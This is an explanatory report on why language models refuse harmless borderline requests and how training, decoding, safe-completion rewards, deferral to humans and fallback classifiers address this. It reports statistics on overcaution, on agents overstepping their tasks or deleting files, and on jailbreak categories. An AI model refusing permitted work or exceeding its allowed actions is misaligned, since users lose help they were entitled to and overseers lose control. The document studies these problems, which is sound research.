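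For each training example, the gradient gives the direction in which changing the model's parameters, its internal numbers, would increase the loss fastest. Training moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction, which makes the example reply more probable.

Chen and colleagues found that the gradients of harmful examples resemble one another, so their effects add up. The gradients of ordinary and borderline examples are more scattered. For each borderline request, the researchers calculated one gradient for teaching the model to refuse it and another for teaching the model to help. The combined gradient of the harmful examples was more similar to the refusal gradient than to the helping gradient.

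To see the effect, let $m$ be the model's preference for refusing a borderline request:

$$m=\log p(\text{refusal})-\log p(\text{helpful reply}).$$

A training step of size $\eta$ on the harmful examples changes this preference by approximately

$$\Delta m\approx\eta\,(g_r\cdot\bar g-g_h\cdot\bar g),$$

where the dot products measure how far two gradients point the same way. Suppose that they are 0.6 and 0.2 and the step size is 0.01. Each step then raises $m$ by 0.004. If nothing else changed, 100 steps would raise it by 0.4 and multiply the odds of a refusal by about 1.5, although none of those examples was a borderline request. Helpful borderline examples push the other way, but the harmful examples may outweigh them.

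Lu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by measuring how much training on one request affects the reply to another. This effect was strong between harmful and borderline requests, and it hardly changed during ordinary refusal training. More training of the same kind is therefore unlikely to teach the model to treat them differently.

### Separating harmful from borderline requests

Three training methods from 2026 are meant to weaken this link. Xue and colleagues change the training examples by turning the harmless parts of harmful requests into new requests with helpful replies, so that the model trains on similar wording in both harmful and harmless requests. They used 248 of these new examples instead of about 22,000 general harmless ones.

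The uncensored Llama 3 model refused 96 per cent of ordinary school mathematics problems after training with the general examples, but only 1 per cent after training with the matched examples. However, the matched examples also led it to answer 8 per cent of the harmful requests in one test, Sorry-Bench, compared with 1.4 per cent with the general examples. The model trained with the general examples had also gone wrong much more than the models Lu and colleagues trained, so there was unusually large room for improvement.

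Lu and colleagues' method, contrastive refinement, adds a stage before refusal training. They give the model 250 borderline and 500 harmful requests, and train it so that its activations at a middle layer differ more between the two kinds. They keep the later layers fixed during this stage, then carry out refusal training as usual.

Contrastive refinement worked better than adding the borderline requests, with helpful replies, to the refusal training. On OR-Bench, a separate set of borderline requests, Qwen2.5-7B refused 66 per cent after standard training, 47 per cent with the extra examples and 29 per cent with contrastive refinement. Safe replies to harmful requests fell only from 95 to 94 per cent. But when another model compared answers to general requests, it chose the refined model's only 45.8 per cent of the time. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on a set of hard science questions also fell,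 from 56 to 51 per cent.

Chen and colleagues combine contrastive learning with a change to the gradients, in a method they call GOAL. They find the main directions that the gradients of harmful examples share, and remove those directions from the gradients of borderline examples:

$$\tilde g=g-Pg,$$

where $Pg$ is the part of the borderline gradient that lies along the shared directions. Lessons on how to answer borderline requests should then no longer reinforce refusal by accident.

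GOAL does not change the harmful gradients, because weakening them could make the model answer more harmful requests. It therefore does not remove the effect of the harmful examples in the formula above, so its success is only indirect evidence for the proposed explanation. Much of the benefit came from the training data. Llama-2-13B-Chat originally declined 80 per cent of the hard OR-Bench requests. Ordinary training on 500 examples, 100 of them borderline, reduced this to 41 per cent, and GOAL, using the same examples, reduced it to 27 per cent.

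### Changing the reply as the model writes it

Developers can also reduce unnecessary refusals without retraining. Qi and colleagues noticed that a model about to refuse a harmless request usually still gives some probability to a helpful opening. When they asked Qwen3-8B how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty, it gave "I", the start of a refusal, a probability of 60.8 per cent. "Sure" had 0.4 per cent. Their method, adaptive contrastive decoding, changes these probabilities for the first few tokens of a reply:

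1. The model calculates the probabilities of the next token twice, once normally and once with the added instruction "Please refuse to answer me!"
2. The system compares the two sets to find the tokens that the instruction makes more likely.
3. If the model's first choice is the same both times, and it is nearly as confident without the instruction, the system makes those refusal tokens more likely.
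4. Otherwise, it makes them less likely.

This approach assumes that a model will refuse a harmful request with or without the instruction, but be less certain to refuse a borderline one. In the Call of Duty example, subtracting the refusal tokens raised the probability of "Kill" to 90.3 per cent and of "Sure" to 9.7 per cent, so the model could begin an answer about the game.

Averaged over three models and three test sets, refusals of borderline requests fell from 29.5 to 19.2 per cent. Refusals of harmful requests stayed at about 99.5 per cent. When Qi and colleagues removed the switch in steps 3 and 4 and always subtracted the refusal tokens, the models refused only 14.8 per cent of borderline requests, but they failed to refuse 2.5 per cent of harmful ones, about five times as many as with the switch.

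The method can correct a refusal only when the model is unsure about it. If a model confidently mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one, its first choice will be the same both times, and the system will strengthen the refusal. This may be why Gemma 2 still refused 63 per cent of the OR-Bench requests.

All four methods used requests from OR-Bench, so we can put their effects on borderline and harmful requests side by side.

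| Method and model | Borderline requests declined, without → with the method | Harmful requests answered or unsafe replies, without → with the method |
|---|---|---|
| Matched examples, uncensored Llama 3 8B | 99.9% → 59.2% | 1.4% → 8.0% |
| Contrastive refinement, Qwen2.5-7B | 66% → 29% | 5% → 6% |
| Contrastive refinement, Llama 3 8B | 41% → 15% | 7% → 9% |
| GOAL, Llama-2-13B-Chat | 41% → 27% | 3% → 3% |
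| Adaptive decoding, Llama 3 8B | 67.2% → 30.9% | 0.7% → 0.9% |
| Adaptive decoding, Gemma 2 9B | 78.7% → 62.6% | 0.3% → 0.1% |
| Adaptive decoding, Qwen3-8B | 30.6% → 16.7% | 0.6% → 0.3% |

The methods can't be ranked by comparing rows, because the researchers started from different models and used different harmful requests and graders. Within each row, the drop in unnecessary refusals is much larger than the change in missed harm. But most of the harmful requests were direct, and the models already handled those well, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would respond to attackers who disguise what they want. The models are also small, and several are old.

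### Reasoning about a request first

A model that reasons before it replies could in principle work out what a borderline request means. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, argue that such reasoning is often a "rubber stamp" for a decision the model has already made. They train a model to consider harmful interpretations in its reasoning and still give a safe answer. On harmful requests, they reward the reasoning for exploring harm, up to a limit, and separately reward the answer for being safe. On harmless requests, they reward helpfulness.

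Their model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, scored 0.930 on a combined measure of safety and compliance. A version trained with a single safety reward on the harmful requests scored 0.892. The combined measure is the quadratic mean,

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{safety}^2+\text{compliance}^2}{2}},$$

which is a poor choice for this purpose. A model that refuses everything would have a safety of 1 and a compliance of 0, and still score 0.71. A model with 100 per cent safety and 80 per cent compliance would also score slightly higher than one with 90 per cent on both. The improvement is encouraging, but the combined score doesn't reveal how many harmless requests the model turned down.

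In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train models to make safety decisions before they start reasoning. In a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, this raised the refusal rate from 34.0 to 94.6 per cent for harmful requests and from 4.0 to 11.4 per cent for ordinary harmless ones. Across the six models tested, refusals of harmless requests rose in four and fell in two.

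### Safe completions

Interpreting requests more accurately cannot settle every case, because some users' intentions are unknowable. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks how to ignite fireworks. The user may be preparing a Fourth of July display or building a bomb.

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, asked OpenAI's o3 model for the electrical details of such a system in two ways. o3 answered one version in full and refused the other, which asked for the same information but sounded slightly more suspicious. It had learned to judge the user's apparent intent and either comply or refuse. If it misjudged that intent, it could give dangerous instructions to an attacker or nothing to a professional.

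With GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI introduced the alternative of judging the reply. It changed its policy on illicit behaviour so that the test is whether a reply would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, the model may give a broad overview of well-known methods of car theft, but not detailed instructions. Intent still matters in clear cases. If a user announces a plan to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give even general information.

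The training has two stages. In the first, a model receives each request together with the relevant safety policy, reasons about the policy and writes a reply. A second model filters out unsafe replies. OpenAI then trains on the remaining reasoning and replies without showing the policy, so that the model learns to apply it from memory. The model learns to choose among three kinds of response:

- **Direct answer:** it answers in full if the request is harmless.
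- **Safe completion:** it gives general guidance without operational details if the policy restricts the subject but does not forbid it.
- **Refusal with redirection:** it declines if it cannot safely help even in part, briefly explains why and offers constructive alternatives.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. Two reward models score each reply from 0 to 1. The safety score $s$ is 1 if the reply fully complies with the policy, 0 if it seriously violates it, and in between for minor violations. The helpfulness score $h$ can be high for either of two reasons: the reply does what the user asked, or it serves the user's underlying needs through good alternatives and a clear explanation. The final reward is

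$$r=h\times s.$$

The table works through three possible replies to a dual-use request, with invented scores.

| Reply | Helpfulness $h$ | Safety $s$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full but risky answer | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Partial, safe answer | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The partial answer gets the highest reward, so training makes replies like it more likely. If the reward measured only safety, the bare refusal would have scored just as well. Because the helpfulness and safety scores are multiplied, a seriously unsafe reply receives no reward, however helpful it is.

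However, the reward can still favour a less safe answer over a completely safe one. If the full answer had a safety score of 0.7, it would earn 0.70 and beat the completely safe partial answer. The reward can also lead to unnecessary refusals if the safety scores are wrong. If the full answer were harmless but the reward model gave it a safety score of 0.5, it would earn 0.50, and training would favour the partial answer. The system still has to tell harmful from harmless, but it now does so by judging replies.

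### How well safe completions work

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related requests from real ChatGPT use. About two thirds concerned illicit behaviour, and the rest erotic content, hate or sensitive information. Each model responded to every request four times.

The study compared two pairs of models. The controlled pair resembled OpenAI's o4-mini and differed only in safety training, with one model trained to refuse and the other trained to give safe completions. The production pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. That comparison is closer to real use, but GPT-5 Thinking was also newer and more capable, so safe completions cannot account for all of its advantage.

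A reasoning model labelled each request as benign, dual-use or malicious, and each reply as safe or unsafe. It rated the helpfulness of safe replies from 1, for a bare refusal, to 4, for a full answer. The table compares the models trained on safe completions with those trained to refuse.

| Intent | Controlled pair: safety | Controlled pair: helpfulness | Production pair: safety | Production pair: helpfulness |
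|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Slightly higher | Higher | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Slightly higher | 9 points higher | Higher |
| Malicious | Similar | More than 1.0 higher | 10 points higher | Much higher |

In the controlled pair, the model trained on safe completions was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, but its unsafe replies tended to be less serious. GPT-5's unsafe replies also tended to be less serious than o3's on a separate set of 620 requests related to biological risks. Of GPT-5's unsafe replies, 14.7 per cent posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's.

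### Unnecessary refusals that the scores can hide

The helpfulness results are weaker evidence than they appear because the average includes only safe replies. In the fireworks example, o3's full answer counts as unsafe, so it is excluded from o3's helpfulness average. GPT-5 withholds the numbers and suggests following regulations and consulting manufacturers' data, and that reply is included in its average. A licensed professional who wanted the numbers gets less help from GPT-5, but the scores show only a gain in safety. Withholding the numbers may be justified, but an evaluation should still count the lost help.

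The scale also makes it hard to count refusals. A reply earns 3 points if it partly answers the question or offers useful alternatives, so a polite refusal can score as well as a partial answer. Suppose that two models each receive 100 benign requests and all their replies are safe:

| | Full answers (4 points) | Refusals with good alternatives (3 points) | Bare refusals (1 point) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
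| Model A | 90 | 0 | 10 | 3.7 |
| Model B | 70 | 30 | 0 | 3.7 |

Model B refuses three times as many benign requests as Model A, but the two models have the same average helpfulness. Although Model B's refusals are more useful, 30 users did not get what they asked for.

The largest gain in the controlled comparison was on malicious requests, where most refusals are correct. That gain mainly reflects better refusals, which offered safety advice and alternatives instead of "I can't help with that". Some of those requests may have been legitimate, since Yuan and colleagues say their classifier tended to label dual-use requests as malicious. But the benign requests give the best evidence on unnecessary refusal, and the gain on them was small.

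A comparison by human reviewers avoids part of the problem, because it included unsafe replies when judging helpfulness. Three to five reviewers looked at each pair of replies to 2,000 requests about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. In the controlled pair of models, they found the safe-completion model more helpful 53 per cent of the time and the refusal-trained model 30 per cent, and the rest were ties. They rated 90 per cent of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, against 87 per cent for the refusal-trained model. This is good evidence that people prefer safe completions overall, but it combines benign, dual-use and malicious requests, so it doesn't give a rate of unnecessary refusal. To measure that, reviewers would have to count how often each model declined the benign requests, even if it offered something else instead.

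## Handing a case to a person

The people who take over escalated cases also make mistakes and have limited time, so a system should not escalate every case it is unsure about.

### When the person has the advantage

Chow's rule assumes a known cost of declining. When a person takes over, that cost varies from case to case, because the person may be wrong too. Suppose that the system is right with probability $p_m$ and the person with probability $p_h$, an error costs $c_e$ and asking costs $c_h$. Answering then costs $(1-p_m)\,c_e$ on average and escalating costs $c_h+(1-p_h)\,c_e$, so escalating is cheaper when

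$$p_h-p_m>\frac{c_h}{c_e}.$$

If the penalty is 10 for an error and 1 for asking, the system should ask only when the person is more than 10 percentage points more likely than it is to be right. If the person is always right, this reduces to Chow's rule. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a similar threshold for an AI agent that can hand its task to a more reliable one. It also counts the work still to be done, which makes handing over early more attractive.

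An AI system's uncertainty alone is a poor guide to which cases it should hand to a person. In an invented example, a hospital has 300 scans and its radiologist has time to read only 100.

| Scans | Model right | Radiologist right |
|---|---|---|
| 100 blurred | 60% | 55% |
| 100 showing an unusual disease | 80% | 95% |
| 100 routine | 95% | 90% |

The model alone would make 40 + 20 + 5 = 65 errors. If it hands the radiologist the blurred scans, where it is least confident, the total rises to 70, because the radiologist does even worse on them. If it hands over the cases of the unusual disease instead, the total falls to 50. Better calibration would not help the model choose, since its confidence contains no information about the radiologist.

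People and AI systems can be better at different cases. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports that radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, while the model was better at detecting early scarring of the liver. A system that chose between the model and radiologists reduced the number of scans radiologists had to assess by 74 to 92 per cent.

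Training a system to choose in this way is called learning to defer. Madras and colleagues (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, compared it with training a model to decline on its own uncertainty. Whatever share of cases the two systems passed on, the one that had learned to defer was more accurate. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train such a system from samples of the expert's past decisions. "Ask the expert" becomes one more option beside the possible answers, and the training gives each option a cost. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) writes the cost of asking as

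$$c(x,y)=\alpha\,\mathbf{1}[\text{expert is wrong}]+\beta,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the expert is wrong and 0 otherwise. With the costs above, $\alpha$ is 10 and $\beta$ is 1. The method depends on having enough decisions from the people who will take the cases. If a new reviewer has different strengths, the system may pass on the wrong ones.

### Counting unnecessary escalations

The unnecessary escalation rate is the share of cases escalated among those the system would have handled correctly. Suppose a system receives 1,000 cases and would get 900 right. It escalates 150, including 90 of those 900, so its unnecessary escalation rate is 10 per cent. But 60 per cent of the cases the reviewer receives are unnecessary escalations. The system also handles 40 of the 100 cases it gets wrong without escalating them.

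To measure the rate, the system has to first record the answer it would have given, and then hand the case over. Yao and colleagues did this for their voice assistant.

Some escalations are worthwhile even when the system would have acted correctly without them. A user may want to approve every payment, for example. An evaluation should not count such escalations as unnecessary.

Language models differ widely in how readily they hand a case to a person. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight models on predictions such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking. Each model was told how accurate its prediction was likely to be, then chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person. GPT-5-mini escalated more than half the time only when the stated accuracy was below about 53 per cent, while GPT-5-nano did so below about 91 per cent. If an error is four times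 as bad as an escalation and the person is always right, a model should escalate whenever accuracy is below 75 per cent, so GPT-5-nano would escalate too often and GPT-5-mini too rarely.

Telling GPT-5-mini the costs and letting it reason for longer raised its share of correct choices from 64.7 to 87.1 per cent. A small Qwen model made essentially perfect choices after training on worked examples of the calculation. But when the researchers removed the accuracy figure, which nobody supplies in most real uses, that model made up its own estimates and its score fell to about 84 per cent.

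### What happens in medicine

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (2023) introduced CoDoC, the best-known medical system of this kind, which learns when to rely on a diagnostic model and when to rely on clinicians. On British mammograms, it produced 25 per cent fewer false positives than the usual reading by two people, without missing more cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66 per cent. But Google DeepMind (2023), which helped develop CoDoC, describes the medical settings as hypothetical. The results come from existing records, so they do not show how clinicians would behave if the system sent them only some of the cases.

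Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a study that followed patients as they were screened. Radiologists read only about a third of the mammograms, and the AI cleared the rest as low-risk. The share of women found to have cancer rose by 15 per cent, and the share called back for more tests rose by nearly as much. About the same proportion of those called back had cancer, so false alarms must have risen too. The approach saved a similar amount of work to CoDoC but, unlike CoDoC, did not reduce false alarms.

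Simulations like CoDoC's usually assume that clinicians judge a case the same way whether or not an AI has declined it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians. Each clinician decided how to treat nine patients with acute breathing failure, which can have several causes at once. They judged the first three without AI. For the other six, half of the clinicians saw all of the AI's predictions. The other half saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of predictions likely to mislead them. The table covers the diagnoses for which the AI's prediction was usually wrong.

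| What the clinician saw | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI had deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the misleading predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. The clinicians had confirmed beforehand that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition, yet some may still have taken it to mean that the patient didn't. The difference between 62 and 55 per cent could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. That rise was concentrated among clinicians who had never used such tools, though the study was too small to establish that they differed from the others.

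These results are a problem for learning to defer, because the training data usually come from people working without AI. A designer who measures $p_h$ from such data may overestimate how well the same people will do on escalated cases. The study also used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. A real system would have to choose without the diagnoses, so it would withhold more good predictions and show more bad ones.

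Showing reviewers the model's draft may not help either. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), Bondi and colleagues found that people recruited online judged images correctly 57.8 per cent of the time when they saw the model's prediction and 60.2 per cent of the time when they didn't.

### Late handovers

In customer service, a conversation may already have gone wrong when a person takes it over. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied a randomised experiment from August 2024 with 647 workers on Taobao, a shopping site owned by Alibaba. An AI handled some standard enquiries, and workers took over when monitoring software prompted them to or when they chose to.

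The researchers matched 11,069 of the AI's chats with similar chats that people handled from the start. The table shows how the AI's chats differed from the chats people handled.

| Reason for handover | Share of AI chats | Duration | Customer rating, out of 5 | Customers who came back within a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software found the problem was beyond the AI | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
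| Software detected frustration | 8.6% | +40.8% | −0.93 | +6.0 points |
| Worker stepped in first | 12.3% | +9.5% | −0.52 | −3.2 points |
| No handover | 35.0% | −64.6% | −0.86 | No clear change |

When the problem was technical, workers rescued the chat, but it took longer than if a person had handled it from the start. When the software waited for signs of frustration before handing over the chat, the results were much worse. Workers replied more slowly in those chats, wrote fewer messages and offered fewer solutions. Wang and colleagues think workers put in less effort because the chats seemed beyond saving.

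Late handover is probably only part of the explanation. The software picked out customers who had become frustrated, while the comparison chats included many customers who never did. The workers who stepped in early may also have chosen easier cases.

The AI freed up some of the workers' attention. Workers who supervised it switched away less often from the chats they handled themselves, and customers rated those chats 0.09 points higher. A system that hands too many cases to workers would use up that attention again.

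### Capacity, delay and fatigue

The cost of asking, $c_h$, rises with the number of cases already waiting. Suppose that a reviewer can handle ten cases an hour on average and cases arrive at random. In the standard model of a queue, a case that arrives when $\lambda$ cases an hour are coming in takes an average of

$$\frac{1}{10-\lambda}\text{ hours}$$

from arrival to decision. With 8 cases an hour, that is 30 minutes. With 9.5, it is two hours, and at 10 or more the queue grows without limit. If 1.5 of the 9.5 cases are unnecessary escalations, they make everybody wait four times as long, including people with urgent problems.

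Reviewers may also keep up with a large number of requests by paying less attention to each one. Suppose an AI system takes 200 actions in a day, 10 of them dangerous. If it asks its user to review the 20 most suspicious, including 8 of the dangerous ones, and the user catches half of those 8, the user stops 4 dangerous actions. If it asks about all 200, the user sees all 10 dangerous actions, but if the user catches only a fifth of them, the user stops 2.

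### Agents that ask permission

AI agents are models with tools that let them act, for example by editing files, running commands or sending emails. An agent may pause for a person's input because the software requires permission for certain actions, or because the model decides to ask a question.

Coding agents seem to ask people questions fairly rarely. They escalate 1 to 3 per cent of the time, according to an estimate that *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) takes from *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the coding agent Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped on its own, it was offering a choice between approaches in 35 per cent of cases and seeking approval for an action in 11 per cent.

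Permission prompts are a common way to hand a decision to a person. When Anthropic studied Claude Code, its default settings required users to approve each action. New users turned on automatic approval for all actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 earlier sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users, so many of them were still watching.

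#### Approving without reading

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of Claude Code's plans. Most commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users may reject plans because they prefer another approach.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they deal with permission requests. About 48 per cent said they read them carefully, 34 per cent that they skim them and 21 per cent that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their diligence, so the share who read requests carefully may be lower.

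Anthropic also tested whether people notice danger. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers rejected it. They caught about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue can explain that fall, but not the low rate early in a session. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users.

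Auto mode, the alternative that Anthropic tested, uses a classifier to check each action and blocks those classified as risky. It stopped 89 per cent of the same commands. Willison, a software developer, accepts that this is better than constant prompts but points out that 11 per cent still got through. The comparison also shows the safety gain without showing how many harmless commands auto mode blocked. Auto mode became the default for most individual subscribers in August 2026. It returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

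Approval prompts can also fail because they are hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. Even a careful user could approve a harmless-looking command that runs a destructive script.

#### Do fewer prompts improve review?

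Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day. The assistant attempted 18 actions: 11 that its tasks required and 7 that went beyond them, such as reading private messages. One group had to approve every action. For another group, a model decided which actions needed approval. The third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

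| Who decided when to ask | Prompts per person | Actions beyond the task that were blocked | Time spent on decisions and setting rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody: every action needed approval | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| A model | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

The model requested a person's approval for all 7 actions that went beyond the task and 3 of the 11 necessary ones. If requests to approve necessary actions count as unnecessary, its unnecessary escalation rate was 27 per cent, compared with 100 per cent when every action needed approval. Removing eight unnecessary prompts saved time but did not make people better at blocking the actions that went beyond the task. However, people spent only about two minutes of a roughly 11-minute session on these decisions, so fatigue had little time to develop.

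The users' own rules did worst because people rarely decided in advance what the assistant could do. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about actions that went beyond the task, they approved two thirds of them. Some people joined this group after random assignment had ended, which makes the comparison less reliable.

People evidently read at least some of the prompts and were happy with some actions they had not requested. In the group that had to approve every action, 88 per cent let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21 per cent let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

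#### Needless and missing questions

Many of the questions agents choose to ask are unnecessary. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models tasks on websites, with another model playing users who often left out details. Of the agents' 609 questions, only 24 per cent were about a requirement the user had omitted.

Agents also fail to ask when they should. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removed or obscured several necessary facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks, and let agents ask a simulated person for them. It measured precision, the share of questions that asked for a missing fact, and recall, the share of missing facts that the agent obtained.

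| Model | Precision, database tasks | Recall, database tasks | Precision, programming | Recall, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 55% | 14% | 57% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54% | 23% | 52% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 59% | 48% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 61% | 26% | 35% |

The models could complete most of the tasks when they had all the facts, but at most 39 per cent of the database tasks and 9 per cent of the programming tasks when they had to ask. Trinh and colleagues combine precision and recall in a single score,

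$$\text{Ask-F1}=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}},$$

so that an agent cannot do well by asking about everything. If it finds 80 per cent of the missing facts but only 8 per cent of its questions are relevant, it scores 14.5 per cent. The simulated person treats any question that misses a listed fact as irrelevant, so some of the questions that count as needless may have been sensible.

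*iPrefBench* (2026) tests agents that operate phones. No agent asked for more than 44.3 per cent of the information that only the user could provide, and 60 to 77 per cent of the agents' questions were necessary. With an added clarification stage, agents asked for more of the information they needed from the user and completed more tasks, but a larger share of their questions were unnecessary.

These precision figures measure the share of an agent's questions that were necessary, which is different from its unnecessary escalation rate. An agent that asks two questions in 100 steps, one of them needless, has the same 50% precision as one that asks 50 questions in 100 steps, 25 of them needless. To calculate that rate, researchers would also have to count the steps at which the agent rightly continued without asking.

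They would also have to check what the user wanted. PersonaCUABench includes 343 runs in which an agent lost points on a task that involved taking an action, such as sending an offer. In 138 of them, the agent stopped before the final step, and the user had asked for a draft, asked to review the work or wanted to finish it personally. The automatic check marked those stops as failures.

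## Safety classifiers that send requests to a weaker model

A service that hands a flagged request to another model instead of a person can still reply within seconds. If the other model is worse at the task, an attacker gains less from the reply, but a legitimate user also gets less help. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safety classifiers sent nearly all biology questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

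### How the screening works

A help page, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, explains how the screening works in Claude's apps:

1. The classifiers check the user's message and everything else the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memories.
2. If they flag something, Fable does not answer, or stops partway through its answer.
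3. In most cases the app then runs the request on an Opus model, tells the user about the switch and labels the reply with the name of the model that wrote it.
4. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back.

One false positive can therefore affect more than one reply. Switching back to Fable may not help while the flagged text is still in the conversation. The user may not know which text was flagged, because a classifier can react to a file or a search result. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation. Programmers who connect their own software to Claude have to set up the fallback themselves, and until they do, a flagged request gets no answer.

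Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company trains a classifier from written rules. Anthropic first writes a "constitution" for the classifier, a set of rules that separate allowed content from restricted content. This is a different document from the constitution that shapes Claude's behaviour. The company then asks experts to comment on the rules, produces training data based on them, trains the classifier and checks the result. For example, a rule might allow questions about how vaccines work but restrict instructions for growing a dangerous virus. The training data could then include many requests of both kinds, labelled according to the rule.

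A classifier may block a harmless request because it misapplies the rules or because the rules are too broad. More training examples can fix only the first problem. Fable 5 had the second, because Anthropic chose to block almost all biology queries at launch, so a classifier that stopped a school biology question was working as intended.

### Safety margins

A safety margin is a range of requests that the provider blocks even though they are probably harmless, because a few may be harmful. Suppose a classifier blocks requests with a harm score above 0.5, and 400 requests score between 0.2 and 0.5, of which 2 are harmful. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would block those 2 and also 398 harmless requests.

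The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. With a wider margin, an attacker has to push a request further before reaching anything dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets a request past the classifier, but the request lies within the margin, so the answer is very unlikely to help anyone do harm. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them.

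How wide the margin should be depends on what happens to a blocked request. With a fallback, the user still gets an answer, so what matters is the difference between the two models. Let $q$ be the probability that a request is harmful, $\Delta H$ the extra harm that the stronger model's answer would make possible, and $\Delta B$ the extra benefit it would bring a legitimate user. Sending the request to the weaker model is worthwhile when

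$$q\,\Delta H>(1-q)\,\Delta B.$$

If $\Delta H$ is 10,000 times $\Delta B$, the system should use the fallback whenever the odds of harm exceed 1 to 10,000. Using the fallback even when harm is unlikely makes sense if the weaker model serves ordinary users almost as well but is far less useful to an attacker. If the weaker model can do the same harm, $\Delta H$ is zero and the fallback only gives legitimate users worse answers.

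### The launch of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and at first only a small group of cyberdefence and infrastructure organisations could use it. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, Fable 5's visible fallback covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's outputs to train a competing one).

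Earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic said it went further because well-resourced attackers might want help with risky research and because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, models of this class predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. They did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

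Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, but the rate could still be very high for some users. If 3 per cent of all sessions were about biology and every one of them triggered a fallback, biology would add only 3 percentage points to the overall figure, but biologists would hardly ever get an answer from Fable.

Trivial questions set off the classifiers too. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that "What is protein?" triggered a fallback the day after launch, though the same question got a normal answer soon afterwards. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, describes users whose sessions stopped mid-task.

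Such examples make the classifier look absurd, but other errors harm users more. Opus 4.8 can explain what protein is about as well as Fable can, so $\Delta B$ is close to zero and the user loses little apart from the interruption. A biologist loses much more when the classifier sends a hard, legitimate research question to the weaker model.

### Silent and visible safeguards

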